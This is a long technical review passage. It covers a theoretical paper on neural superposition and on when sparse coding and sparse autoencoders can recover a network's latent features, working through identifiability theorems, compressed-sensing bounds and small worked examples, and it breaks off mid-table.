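# From superposition to sparse codes: Klindt and colleagues on when a network's features can be recovered

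## What the paper argues, and the model of features behind it

*From superposition to sparse codes* is a theoretical paper about how to read the internal activity of a neural network. Its authors are David Klindt of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Charles O'Neill of the Australian National University, Patrik Reizinger of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Harald Maurer of the University of Tübingen and Nina Miolane of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They posted it as a preprint in March 2025, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a revised version in 2026 (volume 8, issue 7) as *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*. The authors call the preprint a perspective. It combines existing results from separate fields into one argument, and its central theorem comes from earlier work by Reizinger, Klindt and others.

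A trained network turns an input, such as a picture, into one list of numbers per layer, with one number per unit (or "neuron"). Interpretability researchers want to know what those numbers stand for. This would be easy if each unit responded to one recognisable property, such as dog snouts or the colour red. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some units do behave like this, but that they seem rare in large language models. Many other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

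The usual tool for separating these features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the recorded activity of the first. Its encoder multiplies the activity by a matrix, adds an offset and sets every negative result to zero. This produces the code, a list of numbers that is usually longer than the original. Its decoder rebuilds the original activity as a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each entry of the code. In the basic version, training reduces both the rebuilding error and the sum of the code's entries, so that most entries are zero on any one input. Researchers then name an entry by looking at the inputs on which it is large.

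Finding a name that fits a feature does not settle whether the feature belongs to the network or to the tool that found it. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a network does not necessarily use a feature that people can describe well. They also cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) say that SAEs and other popular methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

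Klindt and colleagues assume that true features exist and ask under what conditions training, followed by sparse coding, is guaranteed to find them. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine it, apart from some stated ambiguity. Most of the argument depends on how large that ambiguity is.

In late 2026 several researchers disputed the problem itself. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have a single role, or one role that dominates their effect on the rest of the network, although some are genuinely polysemantic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, their colleague at the company Goodfire, goes further. It proposes as a working hypothesis that flaws in the architecture and weak tools made neurons in the early image model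 InceptionV1 look tangled, and that superposition (roughly, storing more features than there are units) was the wrong explanation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

The language-model results concern neurons inside a transformer's MLP blocks. A transformer also has a residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The activity in Klindt and colleagues' model can come from either place, so the problem they study remains, but superposition no longer looks like a safe explanation for every confusing unit.

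### Latent variables and the mixing matrix

In Klindt and colleagues' model, a list z holds the N latent variables, or features, behind an input. In their illustration, every entry is 0 or 1, and a 1 in position 42 means that the scene contains an elephant. An unobserved generator g turns the list into data, x = g(z), which in this example is a picture with an elephant in it. The network f turns the data into activity, y = f(x), a list of M numbers, one for each unit in the layer. The authors expect M to be far smaller than N, because the world contains more kinds of things than a layer has units. But any one scene contains only a few of them, so z is K-sparse, meaning that at most K of its N entries are nonzero, where K is small.

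Both g and f are nonlinear. Adding the pixels of an elephant picture to those of a ball picture gives a blurry double exposure, whereas g, given both features at once, produces an ordinary picture with two objects in it. The argument concerns only the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)), which runs from features straight to activity, and the claim is that h is linear even though g and f are not. If so, y = Φz, where the mixing matrix Φ is a fixed table of numbers with M rows and N columns. Column 42 of Φ is the direction that an elephant adds to the layer's activity, whatever else is in the scene.

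Klindt and colleagues concede that it is controversial to assume the world draws latent variables and then turns them into data, and they compare this assumption to belief in "an ideal Platonic reality". They offer a second reading, in which g instead extracts features from data and discards the rest. The argument then needs only an invertible map between those features and the network's activity. Both readings take the list of features as given. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, so a proof of linearity for one assumed list cannot show that the list is correct.

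### The elephant and the pink ball

A linear map h is additive, meaning that h(z₁) + h(z₂) = h(z₁ + z₂), and any continuous map that is additive is also linear. Testing for additivity takes only three pictures. Klindt and colleagues used GPT-4 to make a picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together, and passed all three through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They added the activity for the elephant to the activity for the ball and used cosine similarity to compare the sum with the activity for the joint picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The sum approximated the joint activity, both for these pictures and for real photographs of a dog, a cat and the two animals together.

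They then ran ten more examples, which the preprint does not show. The baseline was the similarity between the two single pictures. The sum exceeded this baseline in the network's activity (p < 0.00001), but there was no detectable difference in raw pixels (p ≈ 0.88).

One network and a handful of simple scenes are weak evidence for a claim about all pairs of features, and a small p-value shows only that the sum beat the baseline consistently. The baseline is also easy to beat. Suppose that three activity lists share one part, as the lists for any three pictures might, and are otherwise unrelated, with the shared and private parts equal in length. Any two of the lists then have a similarity of 0.5. The sum of two has a similarity of 0.58 with the third, even though the third has only the shared part in common with them, because adding doubles the shared part but less than doubles the private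 part. The same arithmetic applies to pixels, where the authors found no difference, so it need not explain their result. Still, a comparison with sums of mismatched pairs would have been a much better test. Cosine similarity also depends only on direction, so a network that averaged its two objects would pass as easily as one that added them.

If features were exactly additive, with "pink", "ball" and "elephant" each contributing a fixed direction, an elephant with a pink ball would produce the same activity as a pink elephant with a ball. Klindt and colleagues list this, the binding problem, among their open questions. A network that tells the two scenes apart must either depart from additivity or have additional features for pairings such as "pink ball".

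### Three meanings of "superposition"

The preprint gives two definitions of superposition. The first comes from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who in 1990 called a representation superpositional when it is additive, meaning that the representation of "A and B" is the sum of the representations of A and of B. The second is an extension by Klindt and colleagues, which requires that h is linear and that at least one pair of features has directions that are not at right angles. Neither definition depends on the number of features, whereas superposition in the common usage, as Elhage and colleagues put it, means having more features than dimensions.

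These can differ even in very small cases. The table shows four ways to arrange features in a layer with two units. Shi and colleagues also use two of them, the 45° turn and the 120° arrangement.

| Features in a layer of two units | Additive (Smolensky) | Linear with overlapping directions (Klindt and colleagues) | More features than units (common usage) | Do single units mix features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
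| Two features, one on each unit | Yes | No | No | No |
| The same two directions, both turned by 45° | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Two features at 60° to each other | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Three features at 120° to one another | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the second row, both units respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back restores the original code with nothing lost. A polysemantic unit is therefore not proof of superposition. The third row shows that directions can overlap even when the space has room for all of them at right angles. In the fourth row, some overlap is unavoidable, because N is greater than M and a space of M dimensions has room for at most M directions that are all at right angles.

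In the preprint's abstract, superposition means that concepts are linearly overlaid in the network's activity. The journal version's abstract narrows this to mean that systems "linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons", which is only the fourth row. In that case, no linear map can recover all the features, even if Φ is known, so recovering them depends on sparsity.

Overlap alone does not establish whether the features can be read. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt also requires a single decoder to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. With three feature directions 120° apart, recovery is exact as long as only one feature is active and none is negative. When all three are equally active, their directions cancel, and the resulting activity is the same as when no feature is active.

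### The three steps, and what the first one leaves open

The argument has three steps. First, by identifiability theory, a network trained to classify has a linear h if training reaches the optimum. Second, compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a sparse list from fewer measurements than it has entries, gives the conditions under which y still determines z, and sparse coding attempts the recovery without knowing Φ. Third, interpretability measures replace a direct check, since nobody knows the true features of real data. The preprint's abstract describes these measures as "ensuring" that extracted features align with human concepts. The journal's abstract is more careful and describes them as assessing whether the features align, since a score can't ensure that they do.

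Klindt and colleagues trace the procedure through decades of work on word vectors, including a 2012 study by Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell in which a sparse, non-negative code raised precision on an interpretability task from 46% to 92%. They add a theory of why it might work. They acknowledge that the first two steps don't fit together exactly, because their linearity theorem assumes M = N, while the second step is meant for cases where M is smaller than N.

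The claim that a network recovers latent features "up to a linear transformation" is easy to misread as meaning that its units have found the features, give or take a technicality. The phrase names what step one leaves undetermined, and that is a great deal. Take two features, elephant (z₁) and ball (z₂), and two units:

y₁ = 2z₁ + z₂

y₂ = z₁ + 3z₂

Step one has succeeded completely here, yet both units respond to both objects. Anyone who knew the four coefficients could solve for z₁ and z₂, but an observer sees only y. Linearity does not reveal the coefficients, because other features fit just as well. One alternative is u₁ = z₁ + z₂, the total amount of stuff in the scene, and u₂ = z₁ − z₂, the difference between elephant and ball. Then y₁ = 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and y₂ = 2u₁ − u₂, so the activity is linear in u just as it is in z.

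Sparsity makes it possible to choose between the two descriptions. Suppose that each picture shows one of the two objects, at varying strength. The activity then falls on two lines through the origin, one along (2, 1) for elephants and one along (1, 3) for balls. Each picture takes one non-zero number to describe with z and two with u. Sparse coding selects the description with the fewest or smallest entries, so it recovers the directions (2, 1) and (1, 3). It recovers them only "up to permutation and scaling", which means that their order is arbitrary and that an elephant could be one unit of (2, 1) or half a unit of (4, 2). These ambiguities are harmless because each recovered entry still follows one feature.

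*Complete or Sparse*, a follow-up paper by Zhou and Klindt (2026), measured the two grades of recovery separately. It tested the weaker grade by checking how well the best linear map from the network's activity reproduces the true features. It tested the stronger grade with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with its best-matching unit and averages the correlations. An MCC of 1 means recovery up to permutation and scaling, but the score can be high while units are still mixed. If the elephant and the ball had varied independently and by equal amounts, the two units above would have scored 0.92, although the ball would supply a fifth of the variance of the "elephant" unit.

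Zhou and Klindt trained networks with as many units as features on two kinds of synthetic data, each with and without a final step that sets negative activity to zero. All four combinations scored nearly perfectly on the linear measure. Only the networks with this final step that were trained on sparse, non-negative features went on to match single units to single features, and they did so slowly.

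## Why training a classifier could make features linear

*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proved the theorem behind the claim that y = Φz. The theorem applies to the standard design for a classifier. An encoder f turns the input into activity y. A linear classifier then gives each class c a score, written ⟨w_c, y⟩, by multiplying each unit's activity by a learned weight and adding up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Training lowers the cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct class.

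### The assumptions

The theorem needs four things to hold:

- The latent variables z form a point on the unit sphere in N dimensions. Each class c has a fixed point v_c on that sphere, and members of the class cluster around it with a density proportional to exp(κ⟨v_c, z⟩). The number κ sets how tightly they cluster. It is the same for every class, and all classes are equally common.
- The generator g is continuous and never turns two different values of z into the same data.
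- The differences between class vectors span all N dimensions, which takes at least N + 1 classes.
- The layer has as many units as there are latent variables (M = N), the encoder can be any continuous function, and training reaches the global minimum of the cross-entropy over the whole data distribution.

Under these conditions, h is linear.

A sphere is an odd model of how features vary. With two latent variables, such as an object's size and brightness, each measured as a deviation from the average, the sphere is a circle, so an object of extreme size must have average brightness. Zhou and Klindt also call spherical latent variables incompatible with sparsity, which the second step of the argument assumes.

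### From probabilities to a linear map

Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted class probabilities equal the true ones. The network can achieve this here, because g loses no information and f can be any continuous function. At that minimum, take two classes, a and b, and compute the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. On the network's side, the softmax total cancels and leaves ⟨w_a − w_b, h(z)⟩. On the data's side, Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a ratio of two class densities, whose logarithm is κ⟨v_a − v_b, z⟩. The two must agree:

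⟨w_a − w_b, h(z)⟩ = κ⟨v_a − v_b, z⟩, for every z and every pair of classes.

Each pair of classes thus gives one linear equation in h(z). Suppose that there are two latent variables and three classes, with class vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and that κ = 1. Suppose also that training has ended with the weight differences w₁ − w₃ = (1, 1) and w₂ − w₃ = (0, 1). The equations are then:

y₁ + y₂ = 2z₁

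y₂ = z₁ + z₂

The only solution is y₁ = z₁ − z₂ and y₂ = z₁ + z₂. The activity is linear in z, and each unit mixes the two latent variables. A second training run could end with different weights that classify equally well, and its units would mix the variables differently.

The general case works the same way, with N independent equations stacked into Wh(z) = κVz. W and V are square matrices; the rows of W are differences between weight vectors, and the rows of V are differences between class vectors. V is invertible because the class differences span the space. The right-hand side therefore covers all N dimensions, so W must be invertible too. This gives h(z) = κW⁻¹Vz, so the mixing matrix Φ is κW⁻¹V.

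The generator has dropped out of the calculation, so its complexity does not matter. The true log-ratios are linear in z by assumption and the classifier is linear in y by design, so the map between z and y must also be linear. This also limits what the theorem can establish. Suppose someone describes the same pictures using z₁³ in place of z₁. The pictures, labels and trained network stay the same, but the activity is not linear in the new variable. The theorem picks out the variables in which the log-ratios between classes are linear. That these are the properties people would call features is a separate assumption.

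The derivation also covers only the layer that feeds into the linear classifier. Earlier layers feed into other nonlinear layers, so no such equation constrains them, although researchers often train sparse autoencoders on those layers.

### The 2024 experiments

Reizinger and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data. They drew latent variables around class vectors, passed them through a random invertible network to make the data, and trained an encoder and classifier on 1,000 samples. They then fitted the best linear map from the learned activity to the true latent variables and measured R², the share of variance that the map explains on new data. The base setting had 5 latent dimensions, 100 classes and κ = 10. The table gives the average over five runs.

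| Change to the base setting | R² |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 10 dimensions | 97.2% |
| 20 dimensions | 82.1% |
| 10 classes | 97.5% |
| Tightly concentrated classes (κ = 50) | 65.5% |
| Normal distribution within classes | 99.6% |
| Laplace distribution within classes | 85.4% |

The first five settings satisfy the theorem's assumptions about the data, so R² would be 100% at the true optimum. It falls short because a real network is trained on a finite sample, and the theorem doesn't limit how nonlinear a nearly optimal network can be. The drop at 20 dimensions is a concern because real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, though the sample size also stayed at 1,000 as the number of dimensions grew. At κ = 50, the samples cluster tightly around their class vectors, so most labels are almost certain and getting the exact log-ratios right barely lowers the loss. This probably explains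 the poor result.

The team also trained image classifiers on five benchmark datasets with known factors, such as an object's position and size. They trained the networks only to predict the object's category, then used a linear decoder to estimate the other factors from the networks' representations. On Shapes 3D, the decoded object size had a correlation of 0.99 with the true size, compared with 0.21 when the decoder used raw pixels. For vertical position in a set of real photographs, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.44.

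For natural images, they used ImageNet-X, in which human annotators marked how ImageNet pictures differ from the typical case, for example in brightness, texture or shape. They took two networks pretrained on ImageNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 (the network in the additivity test), and trained a linear decoder on the last layer before the classifier to predict each mark. For most marks, accuracy was significantly above the 50% chance level. For "darker" and "brighter", this was true even when the decoder used raw pixels or an untrained network.

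This test can show that a linear decoder can read a property from a layer, but not that h is linear. The marks are yes-or-no labels, so the decoder needs only a flat boundary with more of the "yes" pictures on one side, and a layer that stored z³ instead of z would work just as well. Reizinger and colleagues think the marks are probably not the true latent variables, and they treat the result as only some supporting evidence.

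### More features than units

The theorem cannot cover superposition in the common sense, where a network has fewer units (M) than latent variables (N), as Klindt and colleagues concede. Wh(z) can then span at most M dimensions, while κVz spans all N. The equations therefore cannot hold for every z, so no network of that size can match the true probabilities, which the derivation requires it to do.

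Zhou and Klindt get around this by asking how many latent directions the labels depend on. They assume that the true class probabilities are softmax(W\*z), where W\* is a fixed matrix with one row per class and one column per feature. This assumption replaces the sphere and the clusters, so z can have many other distributions as long as the log-ratios of the class probabilities are linear in z. The label rank r is the rank of W\* after subtracting its average row from every row, which doesn't change the probabilities. It counts the independent latent directions that affect the class probabilities.

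Consider three features: an elephant (z₁), a ball (z₂) and a teddy bear (z₃). The labels are "zoo", "toy shop" and "street". Suppose that the log-ratio of "zoo" to "street" is z₁ + z₃, an animal score, and that the log-ratio of "toy shop" to "street" is z₂ + z₃, a toy score. There are three features, but the labels depend on only two combinations of them, so r = 2. A layer with two units can hold exactly those combinations:

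y₁ = z₁ + z₃

y₂ = z₂ + z₃

This activity is linear, allows perfect predictions, and is in superposition by every definition in use. The elephant's direction is (1, 0), the ball's is (0, 1) and the teddy bear's is (1, 1). The activity also loses information. An elephant beside a ball produces the same activity as a teddy bear, because the two scenes have the same labels.

Zhou and Klindt prove this in general. Whenever M is at least r, every global minimum of the cross-entropy has the form h(z) = Az + ν(z), where A is a fixed matrix of rank r and ν(z) is activity that does not affect the classifier's scores. The proof uses the log-ratio argument again. A layer with at least r units can represent every combination that the labels depend on, so the best network matches the true probabilities. The equations then determine all the activity that affects the scores.

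The term ν(z) can be any continuous function of z, however nonlinear. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, makes the same point more broadly. Adding extra quantities to a layer and giving them zero weight in the classifier changes the layer's contents but not the predictions. Claims about those contents therefore need support beyond predictive success, such as from the architecture, regularisation or direct measurement. A linear classifier with 1,000 classes uses at most 1,000 directions, so in ResNet-50, whose last hidden layer has 2,048 units, at least 1,048 directions fall outside the theorem. A sparse autoencoder trained on that layer has to reconstruct those directions too.

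The assumption that classes are equally frequent matters less. Reizinger and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for many real datasets, but unequal frequencies only add a constant to each log-ratio, which a classifier with a bias term can absorb. Unequal spread within classes has a similar effect in Zhou and Klindt's version of the data model. When they made the spread very uneven in a simulation with five features, the linear fit (R²) fell from 0.995 to 0.960, and adding a bias term raised it to 0.990.

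When M is below r, the best encoder is instead generically nonlinear. To prove this, Zhou and Klindt suppose that some linear map y = Az is best and derive a contradiction. Because M is below r, there must be a line through latent space along which A gives zero activity even though the true probabilities change. The network therefore predicts the same probability for every class all along that line. But an encoder can set its output separately for each input, so at an optimum, no small change to its output at any point on the line can lower the loss there. This requires a sum of exponentials with different growth rates to stay at zero along the line, which is possible only if every coefficient is zero. All classes then share one weight vector, and the network predicts uniform probabilities on every input. Even a slightly informative linear encoder would have a lower loss, which contradicts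 the assumption that A is best. "Generically" means that the result excludes coincidences, such as two classes with identical rows in W\*.

The proof assumes that the latent variables fill a region of N-dimensional space. Features that are exactly K-sparse occupy only thin slices of that space, so the nonlinearity theorem does not strictly apply to the data that sparse coding needs.

To test the threshold, Zhou and Klindt set r = 8 with 64 classes and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units. They compared a linear encoder with a nonlinear one that had three hidden layers, using latent variables drawn from three distributions (exponential, Gaussian and uniform on a sphere). They repeated each setting with ten random seeds and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and true probabilities, which is zero when the two match. Below 8 units, the nonlinear encoder did better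 for all three distributions, but its advantage shrank as the number of units approached 8. At 8 and 10 units, the divergence was close to zero for both encoders.

This confirms the threshold but does not test superposition, because N was also 8, so there were never more features than the label rank. In a separate experiment with 16 features, a label rank of 8 and 8 units, the encoder was linear by construction. Only the proof therefore supports linearity in the case that matters most, where there are more features than units and enough units for the labels. No one has yet reported an experiment in which a network that could have been nonlinear turned out to be linear in this case.

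In this result, linear superposition arises when the labels depend on many features through only a few combinations. The labels then also determine the geometry, up to an invertible linear map. Features that affect the labels in the same way share a direction, and a feature that doesn't affect them has no direction in the part the classifier reads. In the usual account of superposition, by contrast, a network represents more features than it has dimensions because all of them are useful. If the labels depend on those features independently, M is below r, and linearity generically fails.

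The label rank is at most the number of classes minus one. For ImageNet that is 999, so ResNet-50's last layer has enough units whatever the true rank is. ViT-B/16's last layer has 768 units, which might be too few. The smallest GPT-2 model also has 768, and it predicts the next token from 50,257 possibilities. Its last layer is in the linear regime only if the true next-token probabilities depend on at most 768 combinations of features, and no one knows whether they do.

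Label rank also weakens some of the 2024 evidence. One of the benchmark datasets, dSprites, contains three shapes in every combination of size and position. Position doesn't help a network name the shape, so neither theorem predicts that the activity of a network trained to do so will contain position. Yet a linear decoder recovered position with a correlation of 0.99. Something other than the training labels must have preserved it, perhaps the architecture or the pictures themselves, since decoding position from the raw pixels already gave 0.92.

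### Binding and orientation

Shi and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that some concepts are represented linearly, from a strong claim, that all concepts are, and they cite reported counterexamples to the strong claim. Superposition among a chosen set of features requires only the weak claim. Writing a layer's whole activity as Φz is closer to the strong claim, so features that are not represented linearly matter here.

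Binding, the problem of the pink ball and the pink elephant, is one such case. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle with a red square, which has the same z as a red triangle with a blue square if the only features are the two colours and the two shapes. The theorem's assumptions then fail, whatever h is. A generator cannot turn one z into two different pictures, so this list of features is incomplete. The log-ratios for a label such as "contains a blue triangle" also cannot be linear in these four features, because any weighted sum of them is the same for both scenes.

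Adding a feature for each pairing of colour and shape can restore linearity, but ten colours and ten shapes would then need 100 features instead of 20. The activity can be linear in these pairings without "blue" having a direction of its own. If features can always be added afterwards to restore linearity, the claim that a network is linear can fail a test only when the list of features is fixed in advance.

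For a circular feature such as orientation, activity that was linear in the angle would have to jump between 359° and 1°, even though an object looks almost the same at both. Reizinger and colleagues left periodic factors out of their benchmark tests for this kind of reason. A single orientation does fit the theorem if two latent variables, cos θ and sin θ, replace the angle θ. These trace out a circle, which is the theorem's sphere when N = 2.

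The feature then occupies a plane, with no single direction whose strength measures the angle. Cos θ and sin θ are also poor candidates for a sparse code because they are never both zero. Symmetry adds another problem, because a square looks the same after a quarter turn. A picture of a square therefore determines only cos 4θ and sin 4θ, while an arrow needs cos θ and sin θ, so a network given both shapes cannot use one pair of directions for orientation. The set of possible rotations of an object in three dimensions is not a sphere, which Reizinger and colleagues list as a limitation of their theorem.

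## When sparse coding can undo the mixture

Suppose that training has made the activity a linear function of the features, y = Φz, and that the layer has fewer units than there are features (M < N). Knowing Φ is then not enough to solve for z. Because Φ has more columns than rows, its null space contains nonzero vectors n, for which Φn = 0. Adding any of them to z leaves y unchanged, so infinitely many z produce the same y. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers routinely overlook this and assume that a linear map can read back any feature the network stores linearly.

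Take three features in a layer of two units, with directions of length 1 at 120° to one another:

φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), φ₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions add up to zero, so the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). If z is one solution, the others are z + t(1, 1, 1), where t is any nonzero number.

If the true code is (1, 0, 0), the solutions are (1 + t, t, t). Setting t = 0 gives one nonzero entry, t = −1 gives two, and any other t gives three. Someone who knows that only one feature is active can therefore recover it, whatever its sign or strength.

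With at most two active features, the code is unique only if values cannot be negative. If negative values are allowed, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) produce the same mixture, because they differ by (1, 1, 1). Without negative values, the smallest entry must be exactly zero, and only one solution meets that condition. Subtracting the smallest entry of any solution from all three of its entries gives this code.

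In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), then produces the same activity as a salmon colour, (1, 2/3, 2/3). Excluding colours that need all three components removes this ambiguity but also rules out salmon.

Ruling out negative values does not always help. In the earlier example with the elephant (1, 0), the ball (0, 1) and the teddy bear (1, 1), the null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). An elephant beside a ball still has the same representation as a teddy bear, even though neither code has a negative entry.

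### How many units sparse recovery needs

The general condition uses the spark of Φ, which is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. Columns are dependent if some weighted sum of them, with at least one nonzero weight, is zero. If the spark is greater than 2K, no two different K-sparse codes can produce the same activity. If two did, their difference would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Φ would map it to zero. Some set of 2K or fewer columns would then be dependent, which contradicts the assumption.

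The condition is also necessary if values can have either sign. When 2K or fewer columns are dependent, some weighted sum of them is zero. Splitting the weights into two groups of at most K and negating one group gives two codes that produce the same mixture. In the 120° example, the spark is 3, which allows K = 1 but not K = 2. Splitting the weights (1, 1, 1) this way gives the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1).

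Any M + 1 columns are dependent in M dimensions, so the spark is at most M + 1 and recovery needs at least 2K units. For a random Φ, 2K units are also enough to make K-sparse codes unique, however many features there are. But uniqueness is a weak guarantee. Some small groups of columns may be almost dependent, and then slight noise can confuse two codes. Finding the sparsest code can also require searching a huge number of combinations, and computing the spark of a large matrix is usually intractable.

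A stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, deals with both problems. It requires Φ to roughly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse list:

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Φz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The 120° directions satisfy this with δ = 1/2 for lists with two nonzero entries, but fail for lists with three because Φ maps (1, 1, 1) to zero. If the property holds for lists with 2K nonzero entries and δ is small enough, different K-sparse codes produce clearly different activity, and efficient algorithms find the right code.

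This is where the bound that Klindt and colleagues cite comes from. They write that recovery succeeds with high probability if

M > O(K log(N/K)).

The number of units must grow in proportion to the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. The O notation omits a constant factor, which Klindt and colleagues also leave out when they plot the bound for the layer sizes of real models. In the 120° example with K = 2, the formula without its constant gives 2 ln(3/2) ≈ 0.8, so two units would be more than enough, even though signed codes collide in that example.

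The bound also assumes a suitable Φ, and the standard proofs use random matrices. Training does not produce a random matrix, and it can give two features the same direction if they affect the labels in the same way. The spark of Φ is then at most 2, so even a single active feature is ambiguous. We therefore cannot conclude from the number of units alone that a particular network's features are recoverable.

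### Finding the code and the dictionary

Nobody knows Φ for a real network, so sparse coding estimates it along with the codes. It starts from a guess Θ, the dictionary, and alternates between two steps. In the version that Klindt and colleagues give, the inference step holds Θ fixed and finds a code for each recorded activity yᵢ:

ẑᵢ = the z that minimises ‖yᵢ − Θz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The dictionary step then holds the codes fixed and improves the directions:

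Θ = the matrix that minimises Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − Θẑᵢ‖², with every column of length 1

Without the restriction on length, the algorithm could make the directions longer and the codes smaller, which would lower the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

The preprint describes the inference step as non-convex and NP-hard. That is true of minimising the number of nonzero entries, but the formula uses the sum of absolute values, which makes the problem convex for a fixed dictionary. Standard algorithms such as FISTA solve it by starting from zero, then repeatedly taking a small step that reduces the error and moving every entry towards zero. Learning the dictionary and the codes together is non-convex, and an algorithm that alternates between updating each one can get stuck in a poor solution. This also takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to find new codes whenever the dictionary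 changes.

The penalty has side effects, as the 120° example shows. With the true dictionary and λ = 0.1, the algorithm recovers the code (1, 0, 0) as (0.95, 0, 0), because a slightly smaller value lowers the penalty. If values can be negative, it also turns (1, 1, 0) into roughly (0, 0, −1), which gives the same activity with a smaller sum of absolute values. Requiring non-negative values prevents this second error.

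The proofs so far assume that the dictionary is known. Recovering the dictionary is a separate problem, and it can fail even when every code is unique. Suppose that two of the three features are active in every input, with non-negative strengths that spread the activity evenly around the plane. Turning all three directions by 10° gives another dictionary that also reproduces every activity exactly with two non-negative entries, so the activities don't determine which dictionary is correct. If each feature sometimes appears alone, the activities for those inputs lie on three rays, which reveal the directions.

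According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, Hillar and Sommer proved in 2015 that sufficiently sparse and varied data determine the dictionary. Earlier uniqueness theorems assume that both the number of features and the number active at once are known. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, relax this assumption. They assume non-negative K-sparse codes, a dictionary that never shrinks 2K-sparse lists by more than a fixed factor, and data in which every set of K features occurs together at widely varying strengths. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces the activity exactly needs at least K features per input, and one with fewer directions needs at least 2K on some input.

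The theorem does not rule out dictionaries larger than the true one, such as the true directions plus some spare ones. Its richness condition is also very demanding. For a million features with 100 active at once, the data must cover about 10⁴⁴² sets of features. When K is 2 or more, no finite dataset can satisfy the condition, because it requires infinitely many different codes for each set.

Peng and colleagues prove an approximate result for dictionaries that are too small. For a dictionary of m directions, they set a threshold at a constant multiple of the summed frequencies of all features outside the m most common. Any feature more frequent than this threshold has a close match in every dictionary whose error is within a fixed factor of the best possible. The result requires the right choice of K and data in which no feature always accompanies another. If frequencies fall with the square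 of a feature's rank, the number of guaranteed features grows as √m. A dictionary of 10,000 directions would then be guaranteed to contain close matches for only about 100 features, again leaving out a constant factor.

### What a trained classifier inherits

Zhou and Klindt connect sparse recovery to training. The labels depend on r combinations of the features z, written A\*z, where r is the label rank and A\* is the "measurement matrix". With at least r units, an optimal classifier reads activity of the form Az for some matrix A. Theorem 4.4 of their paper states that A and A\* have the same null space.

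The trained classifier must reproduce the true class scores. If A maps some change in the features to zero, that change cannot affect any score, so A\* must also map it to zero. Both matrices have rank r, so their null spaces have the same dimension and must be the same. A dependence among columns is an element of the null space, so A and A\* also have the same spark. If the spark of A\* is greater than 2K, the activity determines every K-sparse code.

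The authors assume this spark condition and do not derive it from training, and it is a strong assumption about the task. Every feature must affect the labels, because a feature that doesn't has a column of zeros in A\*, which makes the spark 1. No two features may affect the labels in the same way, up to scale. Since A\* has r rows, K must be at most r/2. For ImageNet, where r is at most 999, the theorem can cover at most 499 active features, even in a much wider layer.

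Sharing a null space does not guarantee a margin against noise either. If we shrink the second unit's activity by a factor of 100 in the example with 120° directions, the null space and the spark stay the same, and the classifier can compensate with larger weights. But φ₂ and φ₃ now point in almost the same direction, so a little noise makes them impossible to tell apart.

Zhou and Klindt's theorem covers recovering the code once A is known, though their abstract describes the result as letting sparse dictionary learning recover the latent variables perfectly. To learn A from activity alone, one also needs a dictionary theorem and must remove the part of the activity that the classifier ignores.

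### What a linear probe can read

A linear probe estimates one feature by taking a weighted sum of the units' activity. Probing the 120° example along φ₁ gives z₁ − (z₂ + z₃)/2, so the other two features interfere with the estimate. Sparsity limits how many features interfere at once, but a linear probe cannot detect which ones are active and subtract their effect.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions this requires. Reading every feature to within an error ε on any K-sparse input requires the total interference from K features to be less than ε. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep each feature's interference below ε/K. Random directions in M dimensions typically have inner products of about 1/√M, so M has to grow roughly with K². They prove that K² log N dimensions are enough, up to a constant, and that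 no choice of directions and probes can do much better.

The table compares the formulas for a million features, with natural logarithms and every constant set to 1.

| Way of reading the features | Formula | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
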